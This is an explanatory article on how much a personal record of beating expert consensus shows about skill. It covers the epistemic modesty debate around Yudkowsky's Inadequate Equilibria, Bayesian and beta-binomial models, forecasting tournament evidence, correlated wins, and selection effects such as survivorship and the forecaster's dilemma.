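# How much evidence a personal record of contrarian wins provides

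## What it means to cite a record of being right against the experts

A track record is evidence about a person's judgement from how their earlier judgements turned out. Weather forecasters and fund managers have track records, and so, in a looser way, does anyone who has publicly disagreed with experts and later found out who was right. People with such a record often cite it when they disagree again, arguing that others should listen this time because the experts were wrong last time. How much the record proves is partly a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, and partly one in statistics.

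The consensus on a question is the view, or the probability, that the relevant experts held at a given time. A dissent is a claim, or a probability, that departs from the consensus at that time. A contrarian win is a dissent that later proves closer to the truth than the consensus did. A person's record is all of their resolved dissents, including the losses, although in conversation people often use the word for only the wins.

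One well-known version of the argument began when a friend commented on a draft by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who works on artificial intelligence and is not an economist. Yudkowsky had written in a footnote that he would not use Japan to estimate how fast a developed economy grows, because Japan's central bank was creating far too little money. The friend, whom Yudkowsky calls "John", asked how he could claim to know this outside his own field. Japan also had an ageing population, few women in work and heavy regulation, any of which might explain a slump. John had also seen him dissent before and lose. Yudkowsky had endorsed the science writer Gary Taubes's theories about what caused the obesity epidemic and was, by his own account, badly wrong. More recently, John had won money from him in a bet on how fast AI would improve.

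The Bank of Japan changed course within a month, and Yudkowsky treats what followed as confirmation. He tells the story at the start of *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book about when an individual can expect to do better than established institutions. *Book Review* (2017), on the blog Slate Star Codex, called the book, among other things, "a self-conscious defense of the author's own arrogance".

### The dispute over epistemic modesty

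John was asking for reasons, and Yudkowsky thought the question was fair. In the book, Yudkowsky argues against something more general that he calls modest epistemology, the idea that outsiders who disagree with the experts should assume they are the ones who have missed something, however good their reasons seem to them.

Hal Finney, a software developer, proposed an extreme form of deference in *Philosophical Majoritarianism*. He would assume that on most issues the average opinion of all humanity, not just of experts, is a better guide to the truth than his own judgement. He meant this as a default that good reasons could override, though a blogger who responded the same day, in *Believing in the Majority* (2007), took it for a thought experiment. Finney imagines opinions spread along a bell curve, with the truth somewhere to one side of the peak. Only people who are already nearer the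 truth than the average would lose by adopting the average opinion, and on such a curve they are always less than half of the population, so most people gain by deferring. But the argument doesn't show people how to tell whether they are in that minority, and many others will be overconfident enough to think they are. A record of past dissents is an obvious candidate for telling the two groups apart.

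Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, defends deference to experts in *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He argues that in nearly all cases a person's credence (their degree of belief, expressed as a probability) should follow the balance of credences among their epistemic peers and superiors, the people who judge such questions as well as they do or better. In his view, their own conviction should count for no more than one other peer's. Suppose Adam has a credence of 0.8 that a tree is an oak and Beatrice has 0.4. They are equally good judges and have heard each other's reasons. An onlooker who knows only this should settle on 0.6, because over ten thousand such trees this will produce smaller errors than favouring either of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything the onlooker knows about their reliability, so they should move to 0.6 too. Averaging reduces error further when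 more people are included. If their errors are independent, the average of a hundred estimates has about a tenth of the error of a typical single one.

Independence is a big assumption, and Lewis admits that working out which experts to count, and how much they have copied one another, can draw a person back into the details that modesty was supposed to let them skip. He makes a stronger point when he asks anyone who dismisses a body of experts, "How are you better?" Showing that economists predict badly removes only one of their advantages, and they still know more economics than a critic who has not predicted better in the same field.

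A dissent from the experts counts as a win only once something other than the dissenter's own judgement has shown it to be right. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2007) imagines two friends who judge a horse race and consider each other equally reliable. One is confident that Horse A won, the other that Horse B did. If the first friend could reasonably be 70% sure of being right just because the judgement is his own, he would also have gained some evidence that he is the better judge. After enough such disagreements, he would consider himself an expert without anyone ever having checked a photograph of the finish. Elga calls this absurd. Anyone compiling a list of contrarian wins risks the same mistake if they include dissents because they still believe them.

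Nick Beckstead's *Common sense as a prior* takes a position in between, offering rough practical guidelines rather than a rule without exceptions. In Luke Muehlhauser's summary, in *Is my view contrarian?*, a person should start from what a broad coalition of trustworthy people would believe if they had that person's evidence and were trying to be accurate. A dissenter with new evidence can then disagree with what those people currently think, if the evidence would change their minds.

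In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of his book, Yudkowsky recommends deciding case by case whether to trust oneself over a particular institution, rather than following a general policy. He also recommends checking the result wherever possible and betting real money so that one notices mistakes. For someone with no earlier results, he thinks the first one should greatly change how much they trust their own judgment. He plays down how much his claim about Japan demanded of him. He had read the economist Scott Sumner and others, watched for a while to see whose near-term predictions came true, and sided with them, rather than inventing a monetary policy himself. He compares this to picking the likely winner among four runners in a fifty-kilometre race rather than running it. He estimates that a person can expect to improve on civilisation's knowledge between zero and two times in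 a lifetime, but can often pick a side in an ongoing dispute between experts.

He argues partly from incentives. Thousands of people can make money by correcting a mispriced share, so an amateur who thinks a price is wrong is almost certainly mistaken. But the governors of the Bank of Japan earned no bonus when the economy grew, and nobody outside could profit by correcting them, so their errors could last.

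The economist Robin Hanson accepts the point about incentives but doubts that it supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, his review of the book, he agrees that people can often beat official advice by acting for themselves, such as by buying index funds when advisers recommend active investment. But he argues that to tell which of two disagreeing groups of experts is right, a reader has to be a better judge than those experts, not just better than the general public. Yudkowsky points to his familiarity with probability theory and research on bias. Hanson replies that the book contains no evidence that such people are right more often, let alone often enough to justify disagreements as large as those Yudkowsky has in mind.

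Hanson made a general version of this demand earlier in *Contrarian Excuses*, a post that grew out of another argument with Yudkowsky. He wrote that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and that an honest contrarian who wants more than the usual credence from outsiders should point to "strong outside indicators" that correlate with contrarians being right. He rejected four substitutes: that people laughed at Galileo too; that the experts are biased, since contrarians are biased as well; that the contrarians have written in more detail than their critics; and that few who study the matter closely disagree, since hardly anyone except a supporter would have the patience to study it that closely. A record is more promising than any of these because a stranger can check it without first accepting the dissenter's theory.

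### Three questions inside one record

People can cite even a checked record to support quite different claims: that the person is better than other dissenters, that the person is better than the consensus, or that the person's next dissent is right. They tend to switch between these claims.

Suppose that dissents of a certain kind turn out right one time in twenty. That figure is the base rate, the frequency of success before anyone knows anything about the dissenter. A person whose dissents of that kind turn out right one time in four is five times as successful as the usual dissenter, but their next dissent is still probably wrong if nothing else is known about it.

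Suppose a person's contrarian ideas turn out to be right a quarter of the time. Whether that person did better than the consensus depends on what they claimed. If they said each time that the experts were wrong, they were mistaken in three cases out of four, and someone who always sided with the experts did better. But if they said "25%" where the experts said "5%", their probabilities were more accurate than the experts'. Such a person can deserve more trust than the consensus even though each of their unpopular ideas is more likely to be false than true.

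Lewis thinks that the best-known contrarians look much like this. He writes that their bold guesses are "right more often than chance, but not right more often than not", and compares them to venture capitalists, who rely on a few large successes among many failures. This is his impression, without a tally, and he adds in a note that some people with a reputation for accurate dissent will simply have been lucky. He advises losing some confidence in a consensus when a good contrarian attacks it, without adopting the contrarian's view. Hanson argues similarly in *Best Case Contrarians* that a contrarian can be wise to make attempts that mostly fail, if success brings large enough gains and failure does little harm. Those gains can justify trying or funding an idea without making it probable.

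Someone with a worse record than the consensus can still be right about the next question, either because they have found a mistake that anyone can verify or because the experts on that question are unusually unreliable.

### Bayes' rule and the strength of the consensus

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine a base rate with evidence about a particular case. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1:9. The rule is

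odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that one dissent in ten of some kind is right, and that some outside indicator of the sort Hanson asks for turns up three times as often among right dissents as among wrong ones. A dissent with the indicator then has odds of 1:9 × 3 = 3:9, or a probability of 25%. It would take a likelihood ratio of 9 to bring the dissent up to even odds. The appeal to Galileo has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since mistaken dissenters can make it as easily as correct ones, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

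One reader, commenting on the book's last chapter, *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, objected that Yudkowsky had left out the base rate, which is easy to do. An analysis of incentives may show how likely society is to have neglected an idea, given that the idea is good. Someone deciding whether to spend money on the idea needs to know how likely it is to be good, given that society has neglected it, and that depends on what share of the ideas that look good before testing really are good.

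A bet that Yudkowsky lost illustrates the rule with a real case of dissent. Experiments had ruled out 90% of the range of masses that the Higgs boson might have, and he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would find it. He suspected that theoretical physics was not solid enough to predict a new kind of particle with odds better than 9:1. If the particle existed and was equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the chance of missing it in the first 90% was one in ten. If it did not exist, the search would certainly find nothing. So the likelihood ratio was 1/10, and odds of 9:1 fell to 9:10, slightly below even. Someone who trusted the physicists at 99:1 would still have been at 99:10, or about 91%. Physicists found the particle in the last tenth of the range, and Yudkowsky concluded that they could make such predictions after all and stopped betting against them.

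The loss is weaker evidence than that reaction suggests. The 9:1 figure implies a probability of about 47% for the discovery, so even someone with complete faith in the physicists would have given it only about twice that probability. The loss would have counted for more against a sceptic who had given the discovery a much smaller chance.

A contrarian win is stronger evidence of insight when the experts were more confident. One hypothesis is that the dissenter knows nothing the experts don't and the experts' probabilities are accurate, so the dissenter wins exactly as often as the experts expect to be wrong. Another is that the dissenter has real insight and is right in 80% of disputes. Against a 60% consensus, an uninformed dissenter wins 40% of the time, so a win favours insight by 80 to 40, a likelihood ratio of 2. Against a 95% consensus, an uninformed dissenter wins 5% of the time,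 and the ratio is 16. It would take four independent wins against a 60% consensus to provide as much evidence as one against a 95% consensus. However, the 80% figure is only illustrative, and very few people can be right that often against experts who are 95% sure. The hypothesis of insight therefore starts from lower odds in that case and needs the larger ratio.

All of this assumes that someone can say what the consensus was, which is often hard. Muehlhauser notes that specialists in arguments about God are mostly believers while philosophers in general are mostly atheists, so an atheist disagrees with most of the first group but not the second. Survey results can also vary within a single field. At a 2011 conference on the foundations of quantum physics, 42% of respondents expected a useful quantum computer in 10 to 25 years, compared with 22% at another conference on the subject two years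 later. In the Japanese case, Yudkowsky's view was a bold dissent from that of the bank's own board, but many economists outside the bank shared it, and he himself says that he was choosing between existing camps. The same win could be worth something like the 16 or something like the 2, depending on which group's view is taken as the consensus.

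## How many wins it takes to show skill

One win against a confident consensus can be good evidence of insight, but people usually cite several. If the disputes are independent, the likelihood ratios of the wins multiply, so enough wins can overcome almost any initial doubt. The number needed depends on how rare skilled dissenters are and how much better they are than everyone else.

### Two kinds of dissenter

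The simplest model has two kinds of dissenter. In this illustration, ordinary dissenters are right 20% of the time, skilled ones are right 50% of the time, and one dissenter in a hundred is skilled. Each win multiplies the odds that a dissenter is skilled by 50/20 = 2.5, the ratio of the skilled dissenter's chance of being right to the ordinary one's. Each loss multiplies those odds by 50/80 = 0.625, the same ratio for being wrong.

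A new dissenter starts with 1:99 odds of being skilled. Five straight wins multiply those odds by 2.5⁵, or about 98, which makes them 98:99, roughly a 50% chance of skill. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 dissenters who each disagree with the experts five times, 100 are skilled, and about three of those will win every time. Each of the 9,900 ordinary dissenters has only a 1 in 3,125 chance of winning all five, but with that many people, about three will.

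Someone with five straight wins is still more likely than not to lose the next dispute. There is about a 50% chance that they are skilled and will be right half the time, and about a 50% chance that they are ordinary and will be right a fifth of the time:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%.

More wins raise this figure towards 50% but never past it, because in this model even the skilled dissenters are right only half the time.

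Two losses almost exactly cancel one win, since 2.5 × 0.625 × 0.625 is about 0.98. Five wins and five losses therefore leave the chance of skill at about 9%, which is far below 50% but much higher than the initial 1%, because a skilled dissenter would typically win half of their disputes. A listener who hears only about the five wins and takes them for the whole record will be badly misled.

### A spread of abilities

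Real dissenters don't come in two kinds. Some are a little better than average, a few are much better, and many are worse. The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each person their own long-run success rate, drawn from a bell-like curve called a beta distribution. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, set the shape of the curve. The average success rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the larger *a* + *b* is, the more alike people are. After *w* wins and *l* losses, the probability that a person's next dissent is right is

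(*a* + *w*) / (*a* + *b* + *w* + *l*).

It is as if everyone had already had *a* wins and *b* losses before their first real dissent.

Success rates average 20% in both of the populations compared here, but they vary more in the first. In the first, Beta(2,8), nine in ten people have success rates between about 4% and 43%. In the second, Beta(20,80), nine in ten fall between about 14% and 27%. The table shows how the chance of being right next time grows with a run of wins in each population and in the two-type model.

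| Straight wins | Two types | Beta(2,8) | Beta(20,80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 21% | 27% | 21% |
| 3 | 24% | 38% | 22% |
| 5 | 35% | 47% | 24% |
| 7 | 46% | 53% | 25% |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | 27% |

With Beta(2,8), six straight wins raise the chance that the next dissent is right to exactly 50%, and a seventh raises it above 50%. With Beta(20,80), passing 50% takes sixty-one straight wins. Each loss requires one extra win to offset it, because the chance passes 50% only when wins outnumber losses by more than *b* − *a*. In the first population, ten wins and three losses are therefore just enough to pass 50%, as are seven wins and no losses.

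The base rate is the same in both populations, so the whole difference comes from how much people vary in ability. A run of wins can come from skill or luck. Skill is a fairly common explanation where some people are much better than others, but luck explains almost every good run where everyone is nearly the same. If all dissenters had identical ability, even an impressive record would not help predict whether the next dissent is right.

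Nobody should take the figure of sixty-one too literally, though. In the Beta(20,80) population, only about one dissenter in two million would win ten disputes in a row, compared with one in 8,400 under Beta(2,8). Long before the sixty-first win, anyone who saw such a run should start to doubt that people are as alike as Beta(20,80) implies.

The estimate of how much people vary would ideally come from the complete records of many dissenters, but luck makes that variation hard to measure. Even if everyone had a true success rate of exactly 20%, luck would give their win rates over ten dissents a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 12.6 percentage points. If true success rates followed Beta(20,80), the standard deviation would be 13.2 points, and with Beta(2,8) it would be 17.1. A few hundred ten-dissent records might be enough to recognise the wide spread of Beta(2,8),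 but it would take many more to tell the narrow spread of Beta(20,80) from none at all.

### What seven wins in ten leave open

Even without knowing how other dissenters perform, a reader can work out which success rates are compatible with one person's results. The Wilson interval is a standard way to do this for small samples. A 95% Wilson interval includes every rate that a statistical test does not reject given the observed result. The test wrongly rejects the true rate about one time in twenty.

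For seven wins in ten, the interval runs from about 40% to 89%, so the result fits both someone who loses most of their disputes and someone who is nearly always right. A person who is right half the time has about a 17% chance of winning at least seven out of ten. For seventy wins in a hundred, the interval narrows to between 60% and 78%. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many disputes, and few people publicly disagree with experts that often.

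Five wins out of five give an interval from 57% to 100% for the person's success rate, while the two-type model put the chance of winning the next dispute at 35%. The interval is higher because it uses only the person's own five results and leaves out the base rate, as if a success rate of 90% were as common among dissenters as one of 20%. It is far too high for somebody who knows that most dissents of this kind fail.

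### How often the worse forecaster wins

So far, each dissent has been counted as simply right or wrong. Probabilities contain more information, and *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) calls counting successes "an extremely inefficient procedure for comparing prediction ability". But even forecasters who state probabilities need surprisingly many questions to show skill.

Nikos Bosse, a researcher at the forecasting platform Metaculus, tested this in *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* with a simulation, where the true probability of every event is known, unlike in real life. He drew 1,000 true probabilities at random between 0 and 1, then randomly generated whether each event happened according to its probability. One forecaster always gave the true probability. For four others, Bosse added random noise to the logarithm of the true odds, a scale on which moving from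 94.5% to 99.5% is a much bigger change than moving from 50% to 55%. He scored all five with the log score, which penalizes forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened, and repeated the whole simulation 1,000 times.

The perfect forecaster averaged a penalty of 0.501 and the noisiest one 0.581. The second noisiest, with half as much noise, gave probabilities that were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. Bosse then checked how often a standard statistical test would show that the perfect forecaster was better, at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 questions, which he considers a lot for a forecasting tournament, and a fairly large gap in skill, the difference was significant less than half the time.

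Bosse also looked at how often a noisy forecaster outscored the perfect one. Over 50 questions, the noisiest did so about 8% of the time, and the one with half as much noise about 24%. The simulated questions were all independent, but he points out that real ones often are not, so a real comparison would need even more questions.

A reader of the post asked whether a difference that is still invisible after 100 questions matters at all. Someone replied that being consistently wrong by 10 percentage points does matter and is still hard to detect. The two comments are compatible. For a single decision, the choice between two similar forecasters may not matter much. But a person who cites their record to show that they are better than the experts is claiming a difference, and the record has to be long enough to reveal it.

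*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains why it takes many questions to separate skill from luck. It uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). If events really have a 50% chance and a forecaster is always off by 10 points, the error worsens the score by an average of 0.1² = 0.01 per question. Luck moves the score on each question by about 0.1. Luck's effect on the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so after 100 questions it is down to 0.01, the same size as the effect of the error. The flawed forecaster then still beats a perfect one about 16% of the time, falling to about 2% after 400 questions.

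In 2010 MacKay won his mathematics department's World Cup prediction tournament. His average score was 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, the head of department, who turned out to have been copying the bookmakers' odds. MacKay had therefore beaten something close to the consensus over 64 matches. But he decided that he had probably been lucky, because his own rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 before it is safe to conclude that they are the best forecaster.

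*Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) studied a real contest in which 57 people forecast 64 matches. It simulated those matches many times, treating the winner's forecasts as the true probabilities. She still came first in only 28% of the simulations. The contest would have needed about 576 matches to give her a 95% chance of winning.

It is even harder to infer skill from a win in a large group. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the best contestants never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. The less accurate contestants' probabilities varied enough for a few of them to be lucky on most questions. When Aldous made even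 the best contestants fairly inaccurate, the winners tended to come from nearer the top. His contestants also made independent errors, which he admits is unrealistic for people who all read the same evidence. Still, the result is a reason for caution about anyone who first came to attention by outscoring hundreds of others.

### Why bold dissents need fewer questions

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) calculates how many questions it takes to show that a forecaster is better than a consensus, in this case prediction market prices. It assumes that each outcome is close to a coin toss and that the forecaster differs from the market by 15 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a real advantage at the 5% significance level, the number of questions is about 0.139 divided by the square of the advantage in Brier score. Detecting an advantage of 0.02 therefore takes about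 350 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 1,400.

An advantage of 0.02 is close to what a perfect forecaster would have under these assumptions. If the forecaster's probabilities are exactly right and the market is off by 15 points, the average advantage is 0.15² = 0.0225, which takes about 275 questions to detect.

By the same formula, people who disagree more sharply with the experts need fewer questions to show skill. For someone whose probabilities are exactly right, the number of questions falls with the square of the disagreement, so doubling the disagreement cuts the number to a quarter. A contrarian who correctly says 50% where the experts say 5% would need about 30 questions. This fits the earlier point that a win against a confident consensus is worth more than a win against a hesitant one. But 30 is still a lot of large disagreements for one person, and the figure holds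 only if all of them are on the list.

### When past accuracy becomes the better guide

A record can be useful without proving anything at the 5% level, as long as it predicts better than whatever else is available. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, studied when this happens, using a tournament funded by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Participants took tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge before the tournament, then gave probabilities for geopolitical events, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election.

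The first season had volunteers and 188 questions. After the first 10 questions had resolved, then after 20, and so on up to 80, the researchers used what was known so far to predict each person's accuracy on the remaining questions. The test scores helped at first, but once 20 questions had resolved, past performance was the better predictor.

But past performance in this comparison included how active people were as well as how accurate they were. Until about 40 questions had resolved, the best single predictor was the number of forecasts a person had made, which partly reflects how often they revised their views. After that, past accuracy was the best predictor. In the second season, which had paid participants and 398 questions, accuracy was the best predictor from the first check, at 20 questions. The researchers suggest that activity mattered less there because the paid participants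 were all about equally active.

Twenty questions is far fewer than the hundreds in the simulations because the test scores are a weak predictor of accuracy. In the first season, the tests and personal details such as education together explained only about 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Predicting better than that is much easier than showing that a particular person is better than another, or better than the experts. The 20 also counts all the questions that had resolved in the tournament, not the number each person had answered.

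Later work has improved the tests. According to the abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a one-hour test explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, though it includes some real forecasting questions and so is partly a short record itself. In an earlier version, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%, according to a blog post with the same title by a veteran of the Good Judgment Project. The veteran also thought it takes about 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The project, a tournament that first identified the unusually accurate forecasters known as superforecasters, ranked thousands of people over seasons of more than 100 questions each and picked the top 2% (Atanasov and Himmelstein 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*).

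These tournaments also give some idea of how much people differ in ability, which is an input to the beta-binomial model. When Himmelstein and his co-authors split the questions into an earlier and a later half, the correlation between people's accuracy in the two halves was between 0.36 and 0.40 in the first season and between 0.54 and 0.66 in the second, depending on how they measured accuracy. If everyone were equally good, it would be close to zero. So forecasting skill varies and lasts at least for months. However, the participants competed with one another on questions somebody else had chosen. People who choose when to disagree with experts might vary more or less than this, which would change the number of wins they need to show skill.

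### Wins that share a cause

Every count so far assumes that the wins are independent. Often they aren't, because a person can make many predictions from a single belief.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in 2023 who has to answer questions about American politics in 2025 and thinks the presidential election could go either way. An honest forecaster would reflect that uncertainty in every answer, but one who wants to top the rankings might do better to pick one winner and answer every question as if that candidate were certain to be elected. This strategy has an even chance of producing an excellent score or a terrible one. The excellent score might include fifty correct forecasts that all depended on one lucky guess about the election.

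People can do the same thing without meaning to. Imagine someone in 2006 who is convinced that house prices are far too high. They predict that prices will fall, a large mortgage lender will fail, the government will rescue a bank and there will be a recession. All four happen. In the two-type model, four independent wins would multiply the odds of skill by 2.5⁴, or about 39, and raise the chance of skill from 1% to 28%.

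Each dependent win should be weighed by how much more probable it was from a skilled dissenter than from an ordinary one, *given the wins before it*. The fall in prices still multiplies the odds by 2.5. But once prices had collapsed, even an ordinary dissenter with the same belief would probably have been right about the rest. If an ordinary dissenter then had an 80% chance of being right on each remaining prediction and a skilled one had 90%, each of those three wins has a likelihood ratio of only 90/80 = 1.125. All four wins together multiply the odds by 2.5 × 1.125³, or about 3.6. This raises the chance of skill to 3.5%, which is lower than it would be after two independent wins.

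As a rule of thumb, if every pair of results has a correlation of *r*, then *n* results are about as informative about a person's success rate as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten results are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones, and adding more never raises the total above two. A reader can rarely measure the correlation between one person's dissents, but can ask whether the person could easily have been right about one and wrong about another. If not, the two count as roughly one win.

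The same correction applies to losses. If one mistaken belief led someone to make six failed predictions, that is closer to one mistake than six. A critic who counts all six separately exaggerates in the same way as an admirer who counts all four housing predictions.

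## Why remembered wins overstate skill

The calculations so far assume a complete list of a person's dissents. In practice, listeners usually hear about a few dissents, and only because they were wins. Only dissenters who succeed become well known. People mention their own successes more readily than their failures, and hardly anyone asks who foresaw an event unless it was dramatic. All of this makes ordinary dissenters look skilled.

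### Lucky people in a large crowd

Suppose 1,000 people each disagree with the experts four times and have a 20% chance of being right each time. The chance of being right all four times is 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so one or two of them will do it. They have no more skill than the rest, and their next dissent still has a 20% chance of being right. But if journalists interview only them, the audience sees a perfect record without seeing the records of everyone else who tried.

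Gardner, in *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus*, makes this point with an octopus that appeared to pick the winners of eight World Cup matches. The odds of calling eight coin flips correctly are 1 in 256, and millions of people made predictions about the tournament, so some were bound to do as well as the octopus. He compares this to fund manager Bill Miller's streak of beating the S&P 500 15 years in a row.

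A manager with an even chance of beating the index each year would have a 1 in 32,768 chance of beating it in all of 15 particular years. But nobody picked out Miller, or those years, in advance. If 1,000 managers had an even chance every year for 40 years, the chance that at least one of them would have a 15-year streak at some point would be about one in three. Miller may still have been skilled, but his streak is much weaker evidence of it than a 1 in 32,768 event would be. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* describes a similar search of more than 25,000 companies over 45 years, which found fewer than 350 whose performance stood out from chance.

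Lucky people can sincerely claim skill. In experiments reported by Chicago Booth, a business school, participants who happened to guess random events correctly tended to credit skill, and the more they credited skill, the better they expected to do in future.

Prediction tournaments have the same problem. In Aldous's first simulation, the most accurate contestants never won, and a simple example of his helps explain why. There are 100 questions, each with a true probability of 50%, and a contestant's score is the sum of their squared errors, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and always scores exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. Someone who says 30% or 70% at random averages 29, but their scores vary more. Among hundreds of such people, a few will be lucky enough to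 do far better than their average. Aldous expects a winning score of around 23, which is better than the perfect forecaster's 25.

Comparing two people chosen in advance is much safer than inferring skill from a place at the top of a long ranking. In his main model, a contestant whose typical error is 5 percentage points smaller than a rival's has about a 75% chance of outscoring that rival over 100 questions.

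Some contestants also gamble on purpose, like the election forecaster described earlier. MacKay expects players in second or third place with a few games left to do this.

### Whether the winners stay ahead

One way to separate skill from luck is to pick the best performers on one set of questions and test them on another. Luck does not repeat, so they tend to be nearer the average the second time, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If people's results on the two sets have a correlation of *r*, someone who was two standard deviations better than average on the first will be about 2*r* standard deviations better on the second, or average if *r* is zero.

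The best evidence of this kind comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran as part of the IARPA tournaments. Each year, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) reports a correlation of 0.65 between forecasters' performance in one year and the next, and says that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status. If the rankings had been pure luck, only about 2% would have kept it.

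Mellers and her colleagues wrote in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (2015) that superforecasters had defied the expected regression toward the mean two years in a row. The 70% figure is surprisingly high, because if scores followed a bell curve with a correlation of 0.65 between years, only about a quarter of the top 2% would stay there the next year.

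Part of the explanation is probably that the project put the superforecasters on elite teams with their own forums. The project's teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals, so the second year measured the effect of this help as well as the skill people already had. Mellers and her colleagues concluded that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Scores may also not follow a bell curve. The 0.65 is better evidence of lasting skill than the 70%, because it covers all the forecasters, most of whom were never on an elite team. Kokotajlo instead treats the 70% as proof that the superforecasters' success was mostly not luck.

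Anyone can apply a similar test to a famous dissenter by setting aside the wins that made them famous and scoring only their later dissents. The remaining record is usually short, but nobody selected it for its success.

### Wins picked from a longer list

Selection can also happen within one person's record. In the earlier model with two kinds of dissenter, if someone's whole record is three wins, the odds of skill rise by a factor of about 16, raising the chance of skill from 1% to 14%.

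Now suppose the person has disagreed with the experts 20 times and mentions three wins. An ordinary dissenter, who is right 20% of the time, would have at least three wins to mention about 79% of the time, and a skilled one nearly always would. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1/0.79, or 1.3. The table shows how quickly three wins lose value as evidence as the number of dissents grows, assuming that people mention three wins whenever they have at least three.

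| Total dissents | Likelihood ratio of citing three wins | Chance of skill |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6 | 14% |
| 5 | 8.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3% |
| 20 | 1.3 | 1% |

The wins are the same in every row, and a listener who checks them will find them all real. The listener would learn more by asking how many times the person has disagreed in total. A critic who lists only the failures makes the same mistake in reverse, and people have made both kinds of list for Yudkowsky.

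Selected examples seem to mislead people even when they know the examples were selected. In an experiment described in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, some participants saw successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college, while others saw ones whose founders had all graduated. Participants acknowledged that the examples were biased, but those who had seen the dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely than the others to bet on a new company founded by a dropout.

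### Checking forecasts only after a disaster

Even a complete list of predictions can mislead people if they consult it only after something dramatic has happened. Economists who had predicted the financial crisis of 2007–08 got a lot of attention afterwards and a reputation for superior forecasting. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people evaluate forecasts only after catastrophes, forecasters get the best evaluations by always predicting catastrophe, so a good forecaster has to choose between giving accurate forecasts and being rated well.

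They demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. The outcomes average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, and the predictable part accounts for a third of their variance. The best possible forecaster knows the predictable part and forecasts exactly that. The second ignores it and always forecasts 0. The third, whom the researchers call the extremist, knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to it every time. The table gives each forecaster's average error over all the outcomes and over only the highest 5%.

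| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst overall but the best on extreme outcomes, because an outcome is usually extreme when the noise is large, which nobody could have foreseen. When the outcome is 2, for example, the predictable part averages only about 0.67, so the best possible forecast is 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's is 1.17 too high. The extremist has no additional information, just a constant error that happens to offset the noise in these cases.

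The effect depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the best possible forecaster also scored best on the extreme outcomes. Financial crises and wars are probably closer to the noisy case.

Judging by outcome can also be unfair to forecasters who did not predict a disaster. Italian prosecutors put six scientists and an official on trial for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. A court convicted all seven of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015. One earthquake is very weak evidence that a low probability estimate was too low, since some unlikely events are bound to happen.

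The solution is to group a record by what the person forecast, not by what happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with supermarket sales. If a manager looks only at the items that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast above zero will have been too high, even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. The manager should instead take all the items forecast to sell ten and check whether they sold about ten on average. Likewise, if a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a financial crisis in each of many years, a crisis should occur in about 10% of those years.

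The economist Paul Samuelson joked, in a column quoted by Scientific American, that Wall Street indexes had predicted nine of the last five recessions. By that count, the indexes predicted all five recessions but also gave four false alarms. Only the share of predictions that came true, five of nine, helps a listener decide how seriously to take the next warning.

For people who care mostly about disasters, Lerch and colleagues recommend scoring rules that give extra weight to the extreme part of the range but still count every forecast, including those for quiet periods. One of these rules compares the probabilities that a forecaster gave to the outcome exceeding various extreme levels with what happened. Under this rule, the best possible forecaster's average penalty is 0.018 and the extremist's is 0.575, so the best possible forecaster again scores better.

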